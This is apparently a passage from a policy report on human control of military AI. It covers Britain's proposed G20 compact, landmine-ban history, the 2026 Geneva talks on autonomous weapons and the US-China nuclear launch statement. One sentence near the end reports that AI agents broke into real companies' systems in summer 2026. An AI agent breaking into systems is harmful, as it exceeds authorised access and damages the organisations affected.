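Britain is now trying to combine the two approaches. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 is small enough to negotiate in one room and includes both the United States and China, which the September Call and the Paris Call lacked. But it works by consensus, so either country can block the text or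 insist on language weak enough for it to sign. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", a phrase usually used for a group of countries that goes ahead without those that decline to join.

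## The campaign against autonomous weapons: majority support and a consensus rule

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments that want binding limits on them have for years faced the dilemma Britain now faces with its Manchester Compact. They can weaken a text until every major power accepts it, or go ahead without the powers that refuse. By September 2026, 130 states supported some kind of legally binding instrument on these weapons. Yet in November, governments meeting in Geneva could not agree to "negotiate" one, because the forum gives every member a veto. Campaigners had learned much of their method from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, whose supporters left the forum to avoid the same veto.

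### How the landmine campaign got round a veto

For most of the twentieth century, armies treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment. Six non-governmental organisations (NGOs) founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992 to change that. Some of them treated the wounded or cleared mines in countries such as Cambodia, where people were still losing legs years after the fighting. The campaign used evidence of these injuries to stigmatise mines, so that owning them would become shameful whatever their military value. The laws of war already required soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and mines explode under both, so the campaign did not need to establish a new principle.

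Campaigners also questioned whether mines were very useful. A 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found little evidence that mines had decided the outcome of wars. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders urged President Clinton to support a ban, which made the idea harder to dismiss as naive. Dunant had similarly needed to reassure generals in the 1860s.

Governments first took up anti-personnel mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict particular weapons by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed that the mines must be detectable and that some must self-destruct, but they did not ban them.

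That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the draft, and a core group of mostly small and mid-sized states worked closely with the NGOs. To participate fully in the final talks in Oslo, governments first had to endorse the aim of a total ban, and a two-thirds majority could make decisions. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay, and did not sign after the others refused.

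In December 1997, 122 states signed the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Members have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States has not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from one reported case in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty probably contributed to that restraint, though a military that controls the air also has less need for mines.

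### How great-power opposition can help

Margarita Petrova, a political scientist who has studied the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, argues that opposition from great powers can help a norm spread, largely because it lets other states lead. A mid-sized state gains little prestige by supporting a treaty effort that the United States already leads. If the United States refuses, other governments can compete to lead, as Canada did over landmines and Norway did a decade later over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

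A great power's absence can also produce a better text. Negotiators don't have to grant exceptions to win its consent, so the rule stays short and clear, which helps it spread. If the Oslo conference had granted the exception for Korea, other governments with tense borders could have asked for their own.

But the argument applies best where small states can achieve something by themselves. A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers, regardless of what the US military does. A ban on autonomous weapons among countries that have none would protect very few people at first, and its value would come from the pressure it put on other countries. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the great powers were less critical to the landmine norm than they are to a norm about military AI.

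The great power's opposition also has to be fairly mild. The United States refused to sign the mine ban but did not make its allies choose between the treaty and its protection. In the cluster munitions treaty, its NATO allies obtained a clause that lets treaty members fight alongside countries that still use the weapon. Governments that depend on American help would find it much harder to join a treaty if doing so put that help at risk.

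### Withdrawals from the mine ban

The landmine treaty is now also an example of norm erosion. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across much of eastern and southern Ukraine. Ukraine, a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is at war.

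More than 160 states remain, and the five that left gave formal notice and published their reasons, which suggests that the norm still has some force. Norway, which also shares a border with Russia, stayed and warned that departures would make it easier for others to use mines again.

The withdrawals are still a serious warning for anyone planning a treaty without the great powers. The five governments had promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", but gave up that promise when the situation they feared most became plausible. A ban that excludes Russia is least likely to hold among Russia's neighbours, because they are the states most likely to need the weapon.

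### From a small coalition to a majority

Human Rights Watch and six other NGOs formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London the following April. They borrowed the landmine campaign's structure and several of its leaders. But they had no victims to show ministers, since they wanted to ban a weapon before armies came to rely on it. The CCW's members had set one encouraging precedent in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had made them a normal part of warfare.

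The early campaign relied heavily on people's dread of a machine deciding to kill. Article 36, a British NGO, made a more practical demand for "meaningful human control", which shifted the debate to the role of the person using the weapon. An officer who approves a strike without knowing what the target is, or without time to stop it, does not have such control. Diplomats could discuss human control without first agreeing how sophisticated a weapon must be to count as autonomous.

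The phrase "meaningful human control" was vague enough to attract wide support, as "transparency" was in the texts Qiu and Cheng studied. The American military preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders more room to decide what is appropriate. A draft from May 2025 combined terms from both sides in "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but left most of the disagreement unresolved.

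The CCW's members opened informal talks in May 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a negotiating body open to every member, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles prohibited nothing and did not mention meaningful human control. Like the OECD's principles of the same year, they recorded what governments already accepted.

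Austria then led an effort in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Later resolutions received 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support was near its maximum from the start because the resolutions asked for reports and consultations and were not binding. The total hardly moved even when the United States, which had voted in favour in 2023, voted against in 2025.

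Five states had called for a ban on autonomous weapons by 2014, and about 30 had by 2020. By September 2026, 130 supported a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm. Some of this growth comes from counting a broader demand, since a binding instrument might regulate autonomous weapons without banning them all. Even so, support passed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point of a third of all states and then spread quickly, as they would predict, though much less among the states that build the weapons.

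A stricter measure of support is whether a government would negotiate on the basis of the current draft. The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, had been revising a draft since 2024. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the end of that year, the number had reached 46. Another 26 joined in March 2026, partly through a statement by the African members, and four more joined in September. Of these 76 states, Automated Decision Research counted 70 as parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 parties.

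Opponents took an active part in the drafting. Russia spoke more often than any other country at the March session, and the United States was also among the five that spoke ten or more times. In September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea spoke that often. Under a consensus rule, a country that wants to stop a treaty can achieve more by proposing amendments than by walking out.

On 5 September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 parties had agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The 76 states had endorsed versions from before the final week of bargaining, so they do not necessarily support the agreed text.

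### The rival norm of responsible use

While campaigners asked governments to limit autonomous weapons, the United States promoted a norm of using military AI responsibly. It launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it say they will conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them for as long as they are in use, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons.

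Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a parallel series of conferences. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, South Korea the second and Spain the third. They cover far more than weapons, including logistics and intelligence, and companies and researchers attend alongside governments.

| Text | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
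| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 31 at first, 58 a year later | yes | no |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | no | no |

Armies can adopt a norm of responsible use without giving up a weapon, so it reaches the officers and engineers who decide how a system works. Testing and training also prevent accidents, with or without a treaty. A well-tested missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react may save a ship's crew, and few governments want to prohibit such systems.

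The Political Declaration's norm of "responsible use" also competes directly with the campaign's norm. A defence minister who has endorsed the Declaration can say that the country already takes the problem seriously, much as a minister can cite voluntary AI principles when someone asks for a law. The phrase "responsible use" also implies that armies will use the technology, which is disputed for some of the weapons. But many governments support both norms. Austria endorsed the Declaration and kept leading the push for a treaty, so endorsing the softer text does not by itself reduce support for the stricter one.

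The softer norm has also lost support. Its supporters argued that modest voluntary commitments would keep the great powers involved, but China declined to endorse the text in Seoul, and both China and the United States declined in A Coruña. In Geneva, the United States still prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, but its case is weaker now that it has refused the latest voluntary text, which most of its close allies signed.

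### Six days in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so governments had to decide whether to base a treaty on its text. In August, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC had called the text "an ideal basis" for negotiations. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that accompanied their appeal: "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

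Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers. Observers at such meetings include NGOs and the ICRC, which give small delegations legal advice and tell the public who is blocking what. An argument about their rights therefore has some substance, but it also uses up time in a five-day week of talks.

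Seven countries led the push for a binding protocol: Brazil, Mexico and Panama from Latin America, Austria, Belgium and Ireland from Europe, and New Zealand. They wanted governments to negotiate it within one year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). None of the seven is a great power, and Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had worked for the mine ban.

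By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. A government that is open to negotiating might still reject the result. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members, more than the two-thirds needed to settle a matter by vote in Oslo in 1997.

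Among the opponents, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons (Jurist, for both positions). Russia is partly right, because commanders must already distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they choose. But existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about the target a machine will select an hour later, or who is responsible if the machine is wrong. Most participating governments thought the law had not been written with such decisions in mind.

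The talks ran through Friday night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on Saturday morning Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

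It is impossible to tell from this how many governments would have blocked a treaty mandate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. In September, the philanthropic group Lex International had also listed India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. Under the consensus rule, however, one government's public refusal is enough to block a mandate, so other sceptical governments do not have to defend refusals of their own.

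The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument by consensus. The parties still have to settle its contents, and they will decide only when the drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni wants the group to work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can permit under regulation. The ICRC has favoured a similar division since 2021. It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons designed to attack people, and would limit where and when armies may use the rest, and against what targets.

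Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward". That is fair if the comparison is with the previous decade, when the group could discuss possible elements of an instrument but had no instruction to produce one. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

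The postponed decision on legal form may be the most damaging part for the campaign. Drafters of a binding text weigh every word because a court or an opposing government may later use it against them, while drafters of a voluntary framework can be more generous. If nobody knows which they are writing, cautious governments will probably bargain as if the text will bind them and keep the right to make it voluntary at the end. Løvold expects another chance for delay when the finished instrument returns to a CCW meeting for adoption.

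### Stay, move or break away

Supporters of a treaty could give the expert group its two years. The blinding laser ban shows that the CCW can produce binding law, and a protocol that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel accepted would cover most of the countries that matter. Their engineers and military lawyers would have helped to write it, which should improve compliance. But the laser ban is unusual, because the United States came to support it during the negotiations and no major army thought the weapon essential. It suggests that great powers can use a consensus forum to record an agreement, but it is poor evidence that the forum can bring them to agree.

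A consensus rule also leaves a large risk of failure even when every government is very likely to agree. If each of 128 governments had a 99% chance of accepting a given text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. On autonomous weapons, the chance of acceptance is far below 99% for at least two members.

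Moving the negotiations to the General Assembly would remove the veto and still include every UN member. Roughly two-thirds of members already support a binding instrument in general terms, and abstentions do not count in a vote, so supporters could probably obtain a mandate to negotiate. The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Britain, France and Germany joined the treaty, and China followed in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

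The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also came from a General Assembly mandate, and 122 states voted for the text, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Whether an autonomous weapons treaty did better would depend on countries such as South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine, India and the larger European military powers, which have advanced weapons programmes and might accept regulation even if they reject a broad ban.

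A breakaway process on the Ottawa model would be quicker and could finish before the expert group reports in 2028. Its organisers could also choose the rules, and could require participants to endorse the aim in advance, as the landmine group did. If Petrova is right, Russian and American opposition might even attract governments that want to lead. The number of potential participants also looks encouraging, since more states now support a binding instrument than signed the mine ban in 1997.

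However, governments that support a treaty in principle may not support negotiating it outside the CCW. Brazil's joint statements called for negotiations "within the CCW", and some governments signed them because the great powers would take part. NATO members on Russia's border have just left one humanitarian treaty that Russia ignored and are unlikely to join another. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might therefore start with strict rules but few members that own the weapons.

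A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect arms makers even in countries that don't join it. The United States never joined the ban on cluster bombs, but Textron, their last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 as orders fell and export approvals became harder to obtain. The stigma did not stop the United States from sending older cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, when the need seemed urgent. Investors are also much keener on military AI now than they ever were on cluster bombs.

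None of these forums solves the problem of verification. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may start choosing its own targets after a software update. A treaty could require armies to log who authorised each strike and keep the records for investigators, but governments would resist showing them to an enemy during a war, and armies could alter them. Rules on a weapon's design, such as a ban on systems that target people, would be somewhat easier to check because investigators can examine captured or unexploded weapons.

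| Forum | Adoption | Compliance by major military powers | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | any member can block it | best, if they agree | good, though a non-binding text would be easy to abandon |
| General Assembly | likely with a strong majority | uncertain, with pressure on states in the middle | moderate, with wide membership to defend it |
| Breakaway treaty | likely among willing states | low at first, mostly through stigma | weakest near states that stay outside |

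A group of supporting states could work in the CCW until 2028 while promising now to open negotiations elsewhere if the result is not binding. This would give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain, since blocking the text would no longer preserve the status quo. The threat would be credible only if enough governments with serious armies made it. Waiting without such a promise looks like the weakest course, because Russia and the United States will still have a veto in two years.

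The talks have gone on since 2014, and the draft is advanced enough that a second forum would not have to start from nothing. The General Assembly seems the best choice because it is more likely than a breakaway group to bring in hesitant military powers. The case for patience is that a treaty negotiated in anger would harden the division between states that have autonomous weapons and states that do not, and that could happen.

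### What the war in Ukraine does to the norm

Wars will continue while diplomats talk. Countries already develop and use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, Geo News reported in September. In 2021, a UN panel described a Turkish-made drone in Libya that could attack without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode.

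The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong practical reason to reduce human control. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before impact. Manufacturers responded with software that keeps the drone on the pilot's chosen target for the last few hundred metres. A person still decides what to attack. The next change is to let the software find a new target if it loses the first, and the one after that is to let it search an area without a pilot. Each change is small, and an army that refuses it will lose more drones than an enemy that accepts it.

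In the two-developer game, battlefield use raises the payoff from breaking the norm, so the norm needs more disapproval to have the same effect. Battlefield use also narrows what governments will agree to prohibit, because states seldom ban weapons they already depend on and will want the definition to exclude each new system they put into service. A definition that covers only machines beyond any human influence, close to the one China proposed in 2018, would exclude almost everything now in use.

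Some of the hardest cases fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each target. A human approved every strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but few people would call 20 seconds meaningful control. The Israeli military denied that it let a machine identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently. The denial suggests that the army expected disapproval, but it also shows how easily an army can claim to comply with a norm of human control.

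The use of autonomous weapons in war could also eventually strengthen the campaign against them. The landmine movement succeeded with photographs of amputees and testimony from surgeons, and a documented massacre by an autonomous weapon would supply the same kind of evidence. But a military would probably attribute the deaths to a faulty sensor or a careless operator rather than to the lack of human control.

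Three days after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond human control. Hardly any government disputes this. Armies will decide what it means in practice well before 2028, through the software they buy, the policies their AI suppliers set and the training they give the officers who approve strikes. If those officers learn that approval is a formality, their profession will internalise a weak version of human control, and a later treaty will have to change their habits as well as their weapons.

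## Human control over nuclear launch: a narrow norm between rivals

Nuclear launch was the first use of force over which the United States and China publicly agreed that a human must stay in control. They agreed to this in one sentence in November 2024, after ten years of talks on autonomous weapons had produced no rule. The sentence is unsigned, and nobody can inspect compliance with it. Its supporters hoped it would lead to larger agreements, and two years of diplomacy now provide some evidence on whether it did.

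### From three allies to two rivals

The promise began with the three Western nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. In 2022 they submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that come before a launch order. Russia blocked the conference's final document for other reasons, so the promise was still made only by these three governments.

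The United States then tried to spread this norm. It included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but dropped it from the November revision. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment.

China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identified the sentence as the one notable development in the American readout, which otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

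The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let software detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, and still keep its word as long as a leader gave the order.

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in Congress to deny federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill stalled, but the annual defence act of December 2024 included a milder statement of policy.

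| Text | What it covers | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, Britain, France | political promise |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China | political promise |
| US defence act, December 2024 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or the need for human action in carrying out a president's order | United States | statement of policy in a statute |
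| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states | not binding |

### Why the nuclear powers rejected a wider text

Mexico proposed the resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee in autumn 2025, and the committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them are among the nine countries generally thought to have nuclear weapons. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

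According to the United Nations' summary, the resolution demands "human control and oversight" over the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. These systems include the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the computers that process the warnings and the links that carry orders. The demand applies until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

America, Britain and France therefore voted against a text that resembled their own 2022 promise. They may have seen no contradiction, since a government can insist on a human decision to launch and still not want the Assembly to tell it how to run its command system. The United States went further and opposed a broader UN resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It feared "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military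 Use of AI*.

China presumably abstained on the resolution. It was not among the eight opponents in committee, and *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

The resolution's 118 supporters make up 61% of UN members, well past Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point, but they include none of the states whose conduct it addresses. RSIS still values it as a platform for further discussion. The NPT offered no better forum, since its 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed document even though the chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

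### Why Washington and Beijing could agree

The Lima sentence required neither government to change anything. American policy already reserved the launch decision for the president, and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces. A leader who has gathered that much authority has little reason to delegate it to a computer. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching weapons on its own.

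Both countries also had a selfish reason to keep people involved in launch decisions. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to use far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A system that launched automatically on such a warning could have started a nuclear war that destroyed its own country.

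In the two-developer game, the norm had to outweigh the gain from being the only one to race. With automatic launch, that gain is probably negative, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, even if nobody disapproves of automation. Neither side therefore had much need to inspect the other, which suited China. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

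A government that expects a surprise attack would kill its leaders can have a reason to automate much of the launch process. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure that an order to retaliate would get through after such an attack, and Russia has said that the system still works. Most published accounts say that a small crew in a bunker would make the final choice.

### What the promise leaves out

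Nobody outside a government can check whether it is keeping its promise of human control. As with armed drones, a software update could remove that control after an inspector had confirmed it. Neither country would let the other study its command system anyway, because that knowledge would help an attacker disable it.

AI could also influence a launch without making the decision. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and a president might have only a few minutes to choose a response. If an AI system combined the sensor data, put the probability of an attack at 97% and ranked the options, the president would be relying largely on its output. An official who sees only that figure may have no reason to doubt it, unlike Petrov, who had reasons to doubt his equipment. The officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza had the same problem,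 though with far less at stake than in a nuclear launch.

China recognised part of this danger in a 2021 position paper, warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes the paper and argues that bringing AI into the decision-making of two nuclear powers creates new and potentially destabilising risks. The Lima sentence does not address these risks.

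Russia, the other large omission, had made no comparable promise when Biden and Xi made theirs, and it voted against the 2025 resolution. On 19 November 2026, Vladimir Putin, Xi and Donald Trump declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

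### Whether both governments still affirm it

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting, and in September 2026 Lieu and Markey asked Trump to obtain Xi's commitment to human control over nuclear launch. They said the principle was already American policy, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Xi had made much the same commitment to Biden less than two years earlier, so their request suggests they did not regard a statement to a previous president as secure.

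Xi visited Washington later that month. The Chinese account of the visit said "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan reads this as an echo of the Lima sentence, though the Chinese phrase does not mention nuclear weapons.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a broader version, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would cover a nuclear strike, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since someone who presses a button on a machine's recommendation is involved. This is also one American official's account, given in a television interview, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to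 keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Both governments therefore still appear to accept the principle. The evidence is stronger for the United States, which has written the principle into a statute, than for China, whose September statement was about AI in general.

### Testing the step-by-step claim

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima agreement an important first step, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Such claims assume that a modest success gives officials a working relationship and some evidence of good faith, which help them attempt something harder. If that had happened here, the two governments would probably have kept talking, and later agreements would have drawn on the first.

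The United States and China did not keep talking about AI after Lima, and Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue only in May 2026, eighteen months later. In the meantime, the United States voted against both UN resolutions on military AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

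On 20 September Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York but kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of Xi's visit the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round was due in November, but by the middle of that month the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

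Some of this is visibly linked to the Lima sentence. Days before Xi's visit, American and Chinese security experts proposed putting nuclear systems off limits to AI, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks and opening a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) says that the idea built on the principle Biden and Xi had endorsed. A week later, the governments agreed on something closely resembling the hotline. Bessent, however, said the official proposal was needed to increase transparency between the two leading AI powers. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. Those events explain the timing much better than the 2024 sentence does, though the sentence probably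 supplied some of the vocabulary and made the subject easier to raise.

The new agreements did not rest on much trust either. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidents. Lonergan also notes that they contain no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

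The Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and that fear could have led to both agreements without the first helping the second. A small agreement may also be among the first things a government gives up when relations worsen. The United States and China set up regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, and China cancelled them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi were still welcoming the talks' return when they met in Lima.

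### Cheap promises and credible ones

Research on state commitments helps explain why the Lima sentence built so little trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is informative only if an insincere government would be reluctant to make it.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China is firmly committed to human control. If a committed government would certainly make the promise and an uncommitted one would make it 90% of the time, hearing the promise raises their estimate only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. Now suppose China instead took a step with real drawbacks for itself, such as explaining its launch safeguards to American experts, which 60% of committed governments would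 take but only 10% of uncommitted ones. The estimate would rise from 50% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%.

A public promise can still bind a government, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest call this "tying hands". They doubt that it would be enough for powerful AI, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country gains. They add that a government's intentions can change when its leaders do, and that a promise made today has to hold later, when AI may have made breaking it far more rewarding.

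The nuclear promise largely avoids the last problem, because a country would gain little by automating its launch decision. A promise to limit AI development does not avoid it, so a government's record of keeping the first promise is weak evidence that it would keep the second. Actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, are more reassuring. They also point out that rivals may not need complete reassurance. If a country is unsure whether the United States could gain a decisive advantage, or would exploit one, somewhat more reassurance may be enough to dissuade it from a preventive attack.

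### How far nuclear lessons carry over

The Lima sentence mentions AI and nuclear weapons together, which can make them look like one problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences recur across them: AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. A launch decision has almost none of these features. A handful of leaders make it, and everyone knows what the worst outcome would be.

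Hatz still finds the comparison useful, often because of the differences. Several works study the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance, and one of the studies concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. It also argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. On that reading, the shared interest came before the agreement, as it did in Lima.

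Another work in the review suggests that a harder agreement might start with monitoring chips, which inspectors can count. The work argues that if governments did this and prepared the methods in advance, verification could be no harder than problems they have handled before. Washington kept chip export controls out of its September talks with Beijing.

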